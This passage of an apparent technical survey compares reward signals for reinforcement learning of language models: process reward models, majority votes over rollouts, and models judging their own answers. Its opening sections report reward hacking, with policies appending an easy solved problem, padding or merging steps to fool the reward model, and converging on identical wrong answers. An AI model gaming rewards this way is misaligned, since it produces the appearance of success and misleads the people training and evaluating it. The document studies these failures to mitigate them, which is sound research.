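The verdict-only reward depends on one judgment about a whole text, and at first the text could contain anything. The policy learned to attempt the problem and then append a different one that it could already solve. One problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The policy answered 2.5, which was the walking speed, instead of 204. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received the full reward. With either kind of PRM, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. With the ORM, the same collapse happened suddenly at about step 400.

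The format factor f fixes this problem by setting a rollout's reward to zero unless it contains exactly one answer tag and one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer. A program can check the format without evaluating the mathematics.

The step-augmented reward encourages the policy to split its work into trivial steps, because padding raises k/n, the share of correct steps. Maya's rollout earns 0.24 with three correct steps out of five. If it spread the same correct work over 18 steps and kept the two false ones, it would earn 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36. Padding can't lift a rejected rollout above an accepted one, since the share of correct steps is worth at most 0.4 and the verdict is worth 0.6. But when all 16 rollouts get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even small differences into large advantages.

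Rahman and colleagues show one problem that the policy solved in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both solutions reach the same answer, but the longer one uses separate steps to state that one number is in base b and that another is too.

Selective advantage made the number of steps grow even faster. PRM-CoT has trouble judging long solutions and marks few of their steps incorrect. Under this formula, a rejected rollout is penalized only on the steps that the PRM marks incorrect, so a long wrong solution may receive almost no penalty, while a long accepted one keeps nearly all of its credit.

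The global step reward has the opposite effect, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. The formula shows why. If all n steps of a rollout are correct, their rewards of 1/n add up to 1 whatever n is. Standardising subtracts μ once per step, which leaves

$$\frac{1 - n\mu}{\sigma}$$

as the sum for the first step. Whenever the average step reward is positive, each additional step lowers this sum. Suppose the PRM accepts four rollouts, three with five correct steps and one with a single correct step. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.19. The verdict-only advantages are all zero, so the step rewards decide everything. The single-step rollout gets an advantage of +0.77, and the first steps of the other three get −0.26, although every step in the group is correct.

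Merging steps also hides errors. PRM-CoT still tries to divide the merged step into parts, but it usually marks the first part correct, and the policy receives a reward as if that mark covered the whole solution. Gadetsky and colleagues saw a similar exploit when they trained a policy using a PRM that had learned from the uPRM's labels.

Rahman and colleagues name step penalties as the remedy for both splitting and merging, but they don't give a formula. A suitable penalty would have to discourage padding without encouraging a single giant step, and the right number of steps varies by problem. The verdict-only reward with the format check avoids this difficulty because it doesn't count steps. Its results are close to those of the global step reward, so it looks like the sensible default.

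### A fixed reward model or a vote during training

Rahman and colleagues also used the same setup to test agreement without a reward model. For each problem, they took the most frequent answer among the policy's 16 rollouts and rewarded the rollouts that matched it. Accuracy at first kept pace with training on reference answers but collapsed after about 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give identical wrong answers. They conclude that agreement works for producing a reward model's training data but is unstable as a direct reward.

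Their two runs differ in more than timing, however. The PRM's labels came from a stronger model and were votes on judgments, whereas the direct vote was on answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) varied only the timing in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one version, they took the majority answer from the model's current rollouts throughout training. In the other, they took a majority vote on every problem once, before training, and trained on those stored answers. Training with the stored answers was much more stable and gave comparable accuracy, even though no stronger model was used.

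A stored answer doesn't change with the policy, so a policy that starts answering 1 to every problem earns a reward only where the stored answer is 1. If the reward instead comes from a majority vote over the policy's current answers, the same behaviour earns the full reward on every problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small model whose rollouts came to agree almost completely while its accuracy fell to zero.

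Stored labels also have a drawback, because they preserve the mistakes of the model that made them. Repeating the vote with the current policy could in principle correct old labels as the policy improves. The comparison by Shafayat and colleagues suggests that this advantage is often small, so the added risk of repeating the vote seems hard to justify.

A fixed PRM is as stable as stored answers and can also grade new problems, but it is easier to exploit. A program only compares one number with a stored answer, while a PRM has to grade whatever text the policy writes, including text unlike anything in its training data. All three exploits worked against a reward model that never changed. A PRM-CoT reward also takes a lot of compute. One pass through 17,000 problems with 16 rollouts each requires 272,000 written checks, whereas a vote reuses answers the policy has already produced.

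One response is to keep training the PRM on new kinds of mistakes. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that a fixed dataset exposes a PRM to a fixed range of errors. They train a second model to alter correct steps. This model earns +1 for a false step that the PRM accepts, 0 for a false step that the PRM catches, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. Half of the PRM's training data consists of correct steps, and the other half consists of alterations by current and past versions of the second model. They include past versions so that the PRM doesn't forget how to catch earlier kinds of errors.

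When the resulting PRM guided other models as they solved problems, their accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher than with the strongest competing PRM. Juneja and colleagues did not use it as a reward for reinforcement learning, where the policy would determine which errors the PRM has to catch. Their method also needs reference solutions to supply correct steps and to determine whether an altered step is false. Without references, another model would have to decide which altered steps are false, and the PRM could learn to accept any false step that model misses.

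## Rewarding whole answers by a vote among the model's own samples

In *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo and colleagues take the whole reward from a vote among the policy's own rollouts. The method is called "test-time" because the policy trains on the test problems themselves, without seeing their reference answers.

### The procedure and its results

For each problem, one round goes as follows:

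1. The policy writes N rollouts.
2. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each rollout.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label $\hat{a}$.
4. Each rollout that gives this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other rollout gets 0.
5. GRPO updates the policy, and the next round takes a new vote with the updated policy.

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

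In the main experiments, the vote is over 64 rollouts, and the update uses 32 of them. The table gives accuracy before and after training, with a separate training run for each benchmark. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
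| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the vote came close to training it on the reference answers to the same problems.

Some of the improvement in the Qwen base models probably came from learning to stop after reaching an answer, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but 36.3% on the third. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many may have continued past the answer or hit the limit. After training on only those problems, the model scored 71.2% on them and averaged 624 tokens. The gain was 45 points at the easiest level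 but only 17 at the hardest, where Zuo and colleagues think the model lacked the necessary prior knowledge.

Starting scores also depend on the prompt. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.8% on the MATH benchmark with a different prompt and the most probable token chosen at every step. Measuring from 46.7% instead of 64.8% makes the gain from training look much larger.

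### How a model can beat its own starting vote

Training on majority votes can make a model more accurate than its starting majority vote, even though the vote on one problem can only make the most common answer to that problem more common. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote among 64 samples was right on 66.4% of MATH-500. After training, a single sample was right 83.4% of the time, and the vote had risen to 85.2%.

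Repeating the vote lets the labels improve along with the policy, but this doesn't explain how the majority answer to a problem changes from wrong to right.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trace the improvement to the other problems in the batch, whose updates change the same model parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but they estimate that the vote-based update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The updates from wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while those from right labels reinforced one another.

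On problems outside the training set, wrong majority answers became correct about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. Training on reference answers still ended with higher majority accuracy. However, *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes most of TTRL's gains to problems the model could already solve.

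### A vote among eight rollouts

Suppose the policy generates eight rollouts for a problem. Four end in 12, three in 15 and one in 9. The pseudo-label is 12, and the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares the resulting advantages with those a reference answer would give.

| Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | If the reference answer is 12 | If the reference answer is 15 |
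|---|---|---|---|
| Four that answer 12 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| Three that answer 15 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| One that answers 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

If 12 is correct, the vote gives the same rewards as the reference answer would. If 15 is correct, seven of the eight rollouts get the wrong reward (all but the one that answers 9), and training makes the correct answer less likely.

A wrong rollout correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit", and it is more common when wrong answers are scattered. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote found the right answer to only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the rollouts on average, so most wrong rollouts differed from it.

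The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The model solved about 13% of these problems per attempt, so a rule that gave every rollout 0 would be right about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. When the majority answer to a problem is wrong, every rollout that earns a 1 is also wrong.

### Weak majorities get the larger push

If a share p of the rollouts matches the pseudo-label, GRPO's advantages simplify to

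$$\hat{A}_{\text{match}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When 3 of 16 rollouts agree, each of them gets an advantage of +2.08. When 12 of 16 agree, each gets only +0.58. A weak majority is usually less likely to be right, so the least reliable labels give each agreeing rollout the largest advantage.

Subtracting the mean already gives the weak majority a larger advantage than the strong one, 0.81 compared with 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation then increases the ratio between them from 3.3 to 3.6. The division matters much more when the majority is very weak. If only 2 of 64 rollouts agree, their advantage is 0.97 without the division and 5.57 with it.

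The total advantages are closer, because a weak majority contains fewer rollouts. Three advantages of 2.08 add up to 6.2, and twelve of 0.58 add up to 6.9. A problem on which the rollouts mostly disagree therefore influences the update almost as much as one on which most of them agree.

Wilson and colleagues calculated their results with and without the division. Their estimate of how closely vote-based updates follow reference-based ones changed by at most 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The extra weight on weak majorities therefore seems to do little harm over a large and varied batch. But they expect errors to accumulate when the policy keeps returning to the same problems, and TTRL goes through AIME's 30 problems 80 times. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also warns that rewarding the winner of a weak vote can amplify noise.

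### How many samples, and how random

As with repeated checks, a larger vote helps only if the most probable answer is correct. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. The correct answer beats that wrong answer about 63% of the time in a vote among 8 rollouts and 83% of the time in a vote among 64. If the two probabilities are swapped, it wins 37% of the time with 8 rollouts and 17% with 64.

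Large votes also take a lot of compute. With 64 rollouts per problem, 80 passes through the 30 AIME problems require about 154,000 solutions. Using only half of the rollouts for the update saves some training compute, but the policy still has to generate all of them.

The vote depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. If it is too low, the rollouts are nearly identical, and a unanimous group produces no advantages. If it is too high, the answers scatter and the majority is weak. Zuo and colleagues sampled at 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and for models with long reasoning, and at 0.6 for the others. In failed runs on AIME with an unsuitable temperature or batch size, the policy's output stayed highly random throughout training. Zuo and colleagues report that even with good settings, three runs of their released code on AIME differed by up to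 one problem, ending at 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%.

### Matching answers by meaning

The vote also depends on which answers count as equal. If two of the four rollouts that answered 12 in the earlier example wrote "12" and the other two wrote "12.0", a program that compares text would count two votes for each, and 15 would win with three. Mathematical software avoids this by recognising different forms of the same number.

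To extend the vote to free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues developed Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which groups answers by meaning. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. For mathematics, a program makes the comparison. For free-form answers, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judges whether two answers to the question are equivalent, but not which is correct.

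The reward is the share of the G rollouts that fall in the same cluster as rollout i:

$$r_i = \frac{|c(i)|}{G}$$

In the example with eight rollouts, EMPO gives the answers 12, 15 and 9 rewards of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. GRPO's normalisation turns these rewards into advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. If 15 is correct, EMPO still pushes the model in the wrong direction, but it penalises each correct rollout by 0.26, compared with 1 under the ordinary vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the ordinary vote for discarding this information about the runners-up. EMPO also skips problems whose answers are too scattered or too uniform.

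Zhang and colleagues trained on problems separate from the test questions. With EMPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.8% after training on reference answers and 30.7% before training. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1%, while training on reference answers raised it to 54.5%. But the untrained model reached 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples, so much of EMPO's 18-point gain may come from learning how to respond to such questions.

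Accurate matching was critical. An earlier version used a smaller, 300-million-parameter model to compare free-form answers. The model grouped them poorly, and the policy often learned to exploit the reward.

### Intermediate steps that point to the same answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also bases the reward on a rollout's steps, to make it harder for a policy to earn rewards by giving every problem the same answer. Its method, CoVo, stops a rollout after each step and measures the model's probability for every final answer that appeared among the rollouts. In the paper's experiments, a correct rollout's own final answer tended to become the most probable one early and to remain so.

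Consistency (Con) is the share of these stopping points at which the rollout's own answer is the most probable. Volatility (Vol) is the position of the last stopping point at which another answer is more probable, divided by the number of stopping points. For example, if there are five stopping points, numbered 0 to 4, and the rollout's own answer is the most probable at points 1, 3 and 4, its consistency is 3/5, or 0.6. Another answer is last more probable at point 2, so its volatility is 2/5, or 0.4.

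All m rollouts with the same final answer share one reward:

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Con}_i \,\big(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\; \sin \text{Vol}_i\big) \right\rVert + r_{\text{cur}}$$

The last term encourages variety by adding a bonus for unlikely steps. The number of votes an answer receives does not affect the main term, so the single rollout that answers 9 could get a higher reward than the four that answer 12.

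In practice, CoVo's reward is mostly average consistency, and volatility matters less than the name suggests. If all m rollouts have the same volatility, the length of the summed vector divided by m equals their average consistency, however high the volatility is. Differences in volatility can lower the main term, but by no more than 12%, because volatility never exceeds 1.

Zhang and colleagues compared CoVo with the ordinary vote (TTRL) and EMPO in the same setup. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500 was 68.2% for CoVo, 67.8% for TTRL, and 67.4% for both EMPO and GRPO with reference answers. These scores differ by at most four problems out of 500. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the four scores were between 51.0% and 51.8%, and GRPO with reference answers scored slightly higher than the others.

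### Answers to a rephrased question

Co-Reward uses a second wording of each question. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, have the policy answer both versions eight times, and use the majority answer to each version as the pseudo-label for the other. If $\hat{a}$ is the majority answer to the original question and $\hat{a}'$ the majority answer to the rephrased one, the rewards are

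$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat{a}'], \qquad r'_i = \mathbb{1}[a'_i = \hat{a}]$$

A mistake that depends on the wording is less likely to win both votes. Training keeps the question even when the votes differ. If the vote on the original question gives 12 and the vote on the rephrased question gives 15, the policy learns to answer 15 to the original and 12 to the rephrased version.

With Qwen3-8B-Base and training problems from the MATH dataset, Co-Reward reached 81.2% on MATH-500, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary vote and 82.6% for training with reference answers. On GSM8K, it reached 93.7%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary vote. But Co-Reward also trains on twice as many questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the ordinary vote on both wordings of each question, each with its own pseudo-label, the model reached 80.2% on MATH-500 and 93.5% on GSM8K. So nearly all of the gain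 on GSM8K comes from the extra questions, and exchanging labels accounts for about one point on MATH-500.

With another training set, DAPO-14k, the exchange didn't help on MATH-500. Co-Reward scored 78.4% and the ordinary vote 78.6%, compared with 86.6% for training with reference answers. The method also depends on a stronger model, because Qwen3-32B wrote the rephrased questions.

### A vote across several models

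Samples from one model share that model's misconceptions, and rephrasing a question may not remove them. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, instead have four models from different developers vote together and train all of them on the result. Their method, RLCCF, weights each model's votes by its self-consistency, $SC_n$, the share of its own samples that give its most common answer:

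$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{n=1}^{4} SC_n \sum_{k=1}^{16} \mathbb{1}[o_{n,k} = a]$$

Here $o_{n,k}$ is the answer in sample k from model n. Suppose one model answers 12 in 14 of its 16 samples, while each of the other three answers 15 in 6 samples and gives varied answers in the rest. An unweighted vote favours 15 by 18 to 14. With weights of 0.875 for the first model and 0.375 for each of the others, 12 wins by 12.25 to 6.75. The weighting improves the vote only if confident models are usually right. Yuan and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between self-consistency and accuracy on MATH-500, but the models handle that benchmark fairly well.

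The comparison used 700 training problems and 64 votes per problem for every method. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the accuracy of a vote among all four models after training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | GLM-4-9B | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean | Joint vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 33.0 | 34.5 | 23.7 | 30.8 | 48.7 |
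| EMPO | 40.5 | 35.7 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 35.1 | 49.1 |
| TTRL | 40.3 | 37.0 | 39.7 | 24.0 | 35.2 | 48.1 |
| RLCCF without weights | 39.7 | 37.4 | 39.5 | 25.1 | 35.5 | 49.6 |
| RLCCF | 40.6 | 38.5 | 39.8 | 25.5 | 36.1 | 50.9 |

Pooling the four models without weights raises the mean by only 0.2 points over TTRL, so most of RLCCF's advantage comes from the weights. Unweighted pooling also slightly lowers the score of Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because the other models sometimes outvote it when it is right. RLCCF also takes less compute than TTRL, because its four models share one set of 64 samples, whereas TTRL needs 64 from each model.

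The gain depends much more on the model than on the kind of agreement. Every method in the table raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by about 8 or 9 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by less than 2. The ordinary vote therefore seems a reasonable default when a program can compare the answers, and matching by meaning is worth the extra effort mainly for other problems.

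## Rewarding answers by the model's own criticism

A model can criticise and score its own answers, and the score becomes the reward. This also works for proofs and essays. Unlike a vote, which always favours the most common answer, it can give the highest score to a correct answer that appears in only one rollout in eight. The reward now depends on whether the model's judgment agrees with its answer, and the model may repeat a mistake when it judges its own work.

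### From a judgment to an update

The general procedure has four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The same model receives each answer with a judging prompt, which lists what to check.
3. It writes a criticism and ends with a verdict, a score or a choice between two answers.
4. A program extracts the result. GRPO can turn scores into advantages, or the best and worst answers can form a preference pair.

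In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained a model on preference pairs built from its own scores. The model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt. It judged each answer three times, giving a score out of five based on relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answer with the highest average score became the winner, the one with the lowest became the loser, and the other two went unused. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to make the winner more likely relative to the loser. The updated model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

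Training began with human labels. The model first learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. It wrote the judging examples itself, but Yuan and colleagues kept only those whose scores ranked the answers the way people had. This training raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% of pairs. Two rounds of self-rewarding added only three more percentage points. Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2, an outside model, to help choose when to stop training.

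Over those two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its answers also became more than twice as long, and judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the gain in quality may be smaller than it looks. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes the method's weakness in mathematics and has the model judge each step instead.

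Some methods called self-rewarding don't involve criticism. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a reward equal to the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. This reward measures confidence, so we can't use the theory to determine whether written judgments are reliable.

### Rubrics

A rubric divides one overall judgment into smaller ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses 7 to 20 criteria per question, with weights from 1 to 5 for good features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. If $m_k$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, a simple normalised score is

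$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

For a medical question about which scan to use for a suspected stone in the ureter, naming the right scan earns 5 points, explaining why earns 3, stating the conclusion clearly earns 1, and recommending an unnecessary test loses 2. An answer that names the scan and states the conclusion clearly, but also recommends the unnecessary test, scores (5 + 1 − 2)/9, or 0.44. Negative criteria are easy to misread because meeting one means making the mistake. *MetaRubric* (2026) explains this in its grading prompt.

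A rubric can also contain the reference answer. One sample criterion in *Rubrics as Rewards* is whether the response gives "(B)" as its final answer. A model that applies this criterion compares the response with a known answer, so the reward depends on a reference label.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers on subjective tasks such as creative writing, according to a DigitalOcean tutorial. Some rubrics cover broad qualities such as clarity, while others are strict rules, including a ban on opening with praise. The model first learns to judge from preference data labeled by humans, and people also wrote rubrics for it. During training, problems with checkable answers continue to improve its judgment. This provides some outside correction, but better judgment on math problems may not carry over to creative writing.

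### A verifier for proofs and a check on its criticism

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to criticise mathematical proofs and used its scores to reward a proof generator. The verifier lists a proof's problems and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

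Because there were only three possible scores, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while criticizing it for a flaw it didn't have. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade, as judged by the meta-verifier rather than experts, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

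The generator writes a proof and then a criticism of that proof. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the generator's score for its own proof, and m the grade for its criticism. If the format is correct, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

The table gives the reward when the criticism gets full marks (m = 1).

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
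|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Correctly reporting that a proof has failed earns 0.24, claiming that it is perfect earns nothing, and fixing it earns more than either. But s is only the score the verifier assigns, so the formula rewards agreement with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw that the generator correctly reports, the reward drops from 1 to 0.76.

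As the generator improves, the verifier needs harder training examples. Shao and colleagues label new proofs by running the verifier many times on each one. Whenever a run reports a problem, they run several meta-verifications and take a vote on whether the problem is real. A proof gets the lowest score that any run gave it if the vote confirms the problems reported by enough of the runs that gave that score. It gets a 1 if the vote confirms none of the reported problems. They send the remaining proofs to experts or drop them.

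This rule can catch flaws that a majority vote on the proof would miss. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw. A majority of 64 runs would almost certainly pass the proof, but there is about a 96% chance that at least three runs would find the flaw. Meta-verification is meant to keep false alarms from lowering the scores of good proofs. A flawed proof still gets a 1 if the verifier never notices the flaw.

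In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced expert labels entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. The experts' earlier work still influenced both the verifier and the meta-verifier.

The finished model also used its own criticism when solving competition problems. It first generated 64 proofs and 64 criticisms of each, then revised the best proofs in response to the criticisms until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Experts confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

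### The generation-verification gap

Self-criticism can improve a model only if the model judges answers better than it generates them. This may hold for reasoning tasks because, as *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues, a solver has to find a whole chain of deductions, while a checker only has to test each step.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made the condition precise. Their generation-verification gap is the gain in accuracy from filtering or reweighting a generator's answers by a verifier's scores:

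$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here J is accuracy, f is the generator, and $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the same generator with its answers reweighted by verifier g's scores. For self-criticism, f and g are the same model. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, and accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18), or 64%, of the answers it accepts are right, so the gap is 64 − 40 = 24 points. If it also accepted 80% of its wrong answers, the gap would be zero.

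For accept-or-reject verdicts to help, a model has to accept a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. It can therefore "judge better than it generates" even if its accuracy at judging is lower. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and accepts 85% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. Its judgments are 85% accurate, yet 98% of the answers it accepts are right. A judge that accepted everything would be 90% accurate, but filtering with it would not improve the answers.

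The gap varies a lot by task. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model they tested, including a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised that model's accuracy from 9% to 26% but didn't improve the smaller models' accuracy. In general, checking a Sudoku solution is much easier than finding one, but a model must still be able to check it. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of self-improvement.

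*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise finds that mathematics and logic are easier to verify than factual recall. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) seems to contradict the trivia result. Eight open models trained on invented facts could recognise the facts before they could produce them, and they retained recognition better than production after further training on unrelated facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real facts with moderate coverage, such as old basketball scores.

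This is probably because the two studies tested different things. Davidson and colleagues mainly gave models a correct answer or a corrupted one to judge, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model may easily reject somebody else's wrong date but accept its own, because whatever made the date seem likely when it answered still does when it judges. The second test is the relevant one for a self-critique reward, which also has a model judge its own answers.

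Davidson and colleagues also found that models trained on an updated fact gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A reward based on such a model's judgments couldn't separate current answers from outdated ones.

Training on solutions doesn't necessarily maintain the gap between checking and solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model trained to produce better solutions did not get correspondingly better at checking them, whereas training it to check solutions did improve the ones it produced. Judging also seems harder than generating on some tasks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a finding that language models are better at writing software test oracles, which decide whether a program behaved correctly, than at telling which oracles are right.

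### The Countdown experiment

He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 9 and a target of 30, one solution is 4 × 9 − 6. The player needs some search to find it but only two operations to check it.

One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and compared three rewards. In self-verification, the model judged its own expression True or False. The entropy reward was the average log-probability of the tokens in the solution, which favours confident answers. The third reward came from a program that evaluated the expression.

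The paper is ambiguous about which runs used this program for training. Before listing all three methods, it says the true scoring function is used "for reward score computation". But it calls the model's own verdict the "proxy reward used during training" and describes only the third run as training on the true reward. The most natural reading is that the program supplied the training reward for the third run and only measured the results of the other two.

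Self-verification reached higher validation accuracy than the entropy reward with both models. Reward accuracy, here the share of the model's verdicts that matched the program's, dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5. The true reward rose throughout. He and colleagues interpret the dip as the policy trying to exploit the verifier, and the recovery as a sign of real learning.

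The recovery in reward accuracy is weaker evidence than the rise in the true reward. A judge that always answered True would have a reward accuracy equal to the share of puzzles solved, which was rising anyway. But such a judge would have given the policy nothing to learn from, so the rise in the true reward means the verdicts must have carried some useful information. Part of that information may have been about format, since the judge was also prompted to reject missing and malformed expressions.

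The smaller base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. The first prompt listed four checks, such as whether the expression used every number exactly once. The second, which worked, added instructions to be strict, not to look for its own solution, and to reject invalid expressions immediately. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both prompts, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%. The training needed no new labels for the puzzles, but it relied on the models' ability to follow a judging prompt, which came from earlier training.

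He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward because it relies on answers being easier to check than to find. This classification seems too generous, because a model's verdict, unlike a proof checker's, can change along with the policy. The experiment also has no majority-vote run, so it doesn't show that criticism beats voting.

### How many wrong judgments training can tolerate

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, directly varied the quality of a model's self-judgments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about safety and used GPT-5 as an outside judge. The model's verdicts on its own answers initially matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three rounds of self-rewarding raised the quality of its answers, as measured by GPT-5, from 89.9% to 92.2%.

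They then flipped some of the correct verdicts before training:

| Initial match with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no flips) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

Flipping only 5% of the correct verdicts removed nearly all of the gain. The threshold depends on the model and the task, so 80% isn't a general rule. Raw agreement alone is also a poor guide. GPT-5 approved about 90% of the initial answers. If verdicts are simply good or bad, a judge that approved every answer would therefore agree with GPT-5 about 90% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the model itself, but would be useless for training.

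In a second test, Zhu and colleagues froze the judge after the first update while the policy kept training. The judge's verdicts initially matched 72.1% of the time. Answer quality fell by another 0.1 points with the frozen judge, compared with 12.8 points when the judge kept changing, so most of the damage came from the judge getting worse during training, not from its initial errors. A frozen judge can't improve either, but the two rounds of self-rewarding by Yuan and colleagues improved their judge by only three points.

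### Right verdicts with flawed criticisms

A model judging which of two answers is better can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens by comparing each model's criticism with one written by a person. Correct verdicts came with flawed criticisms in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

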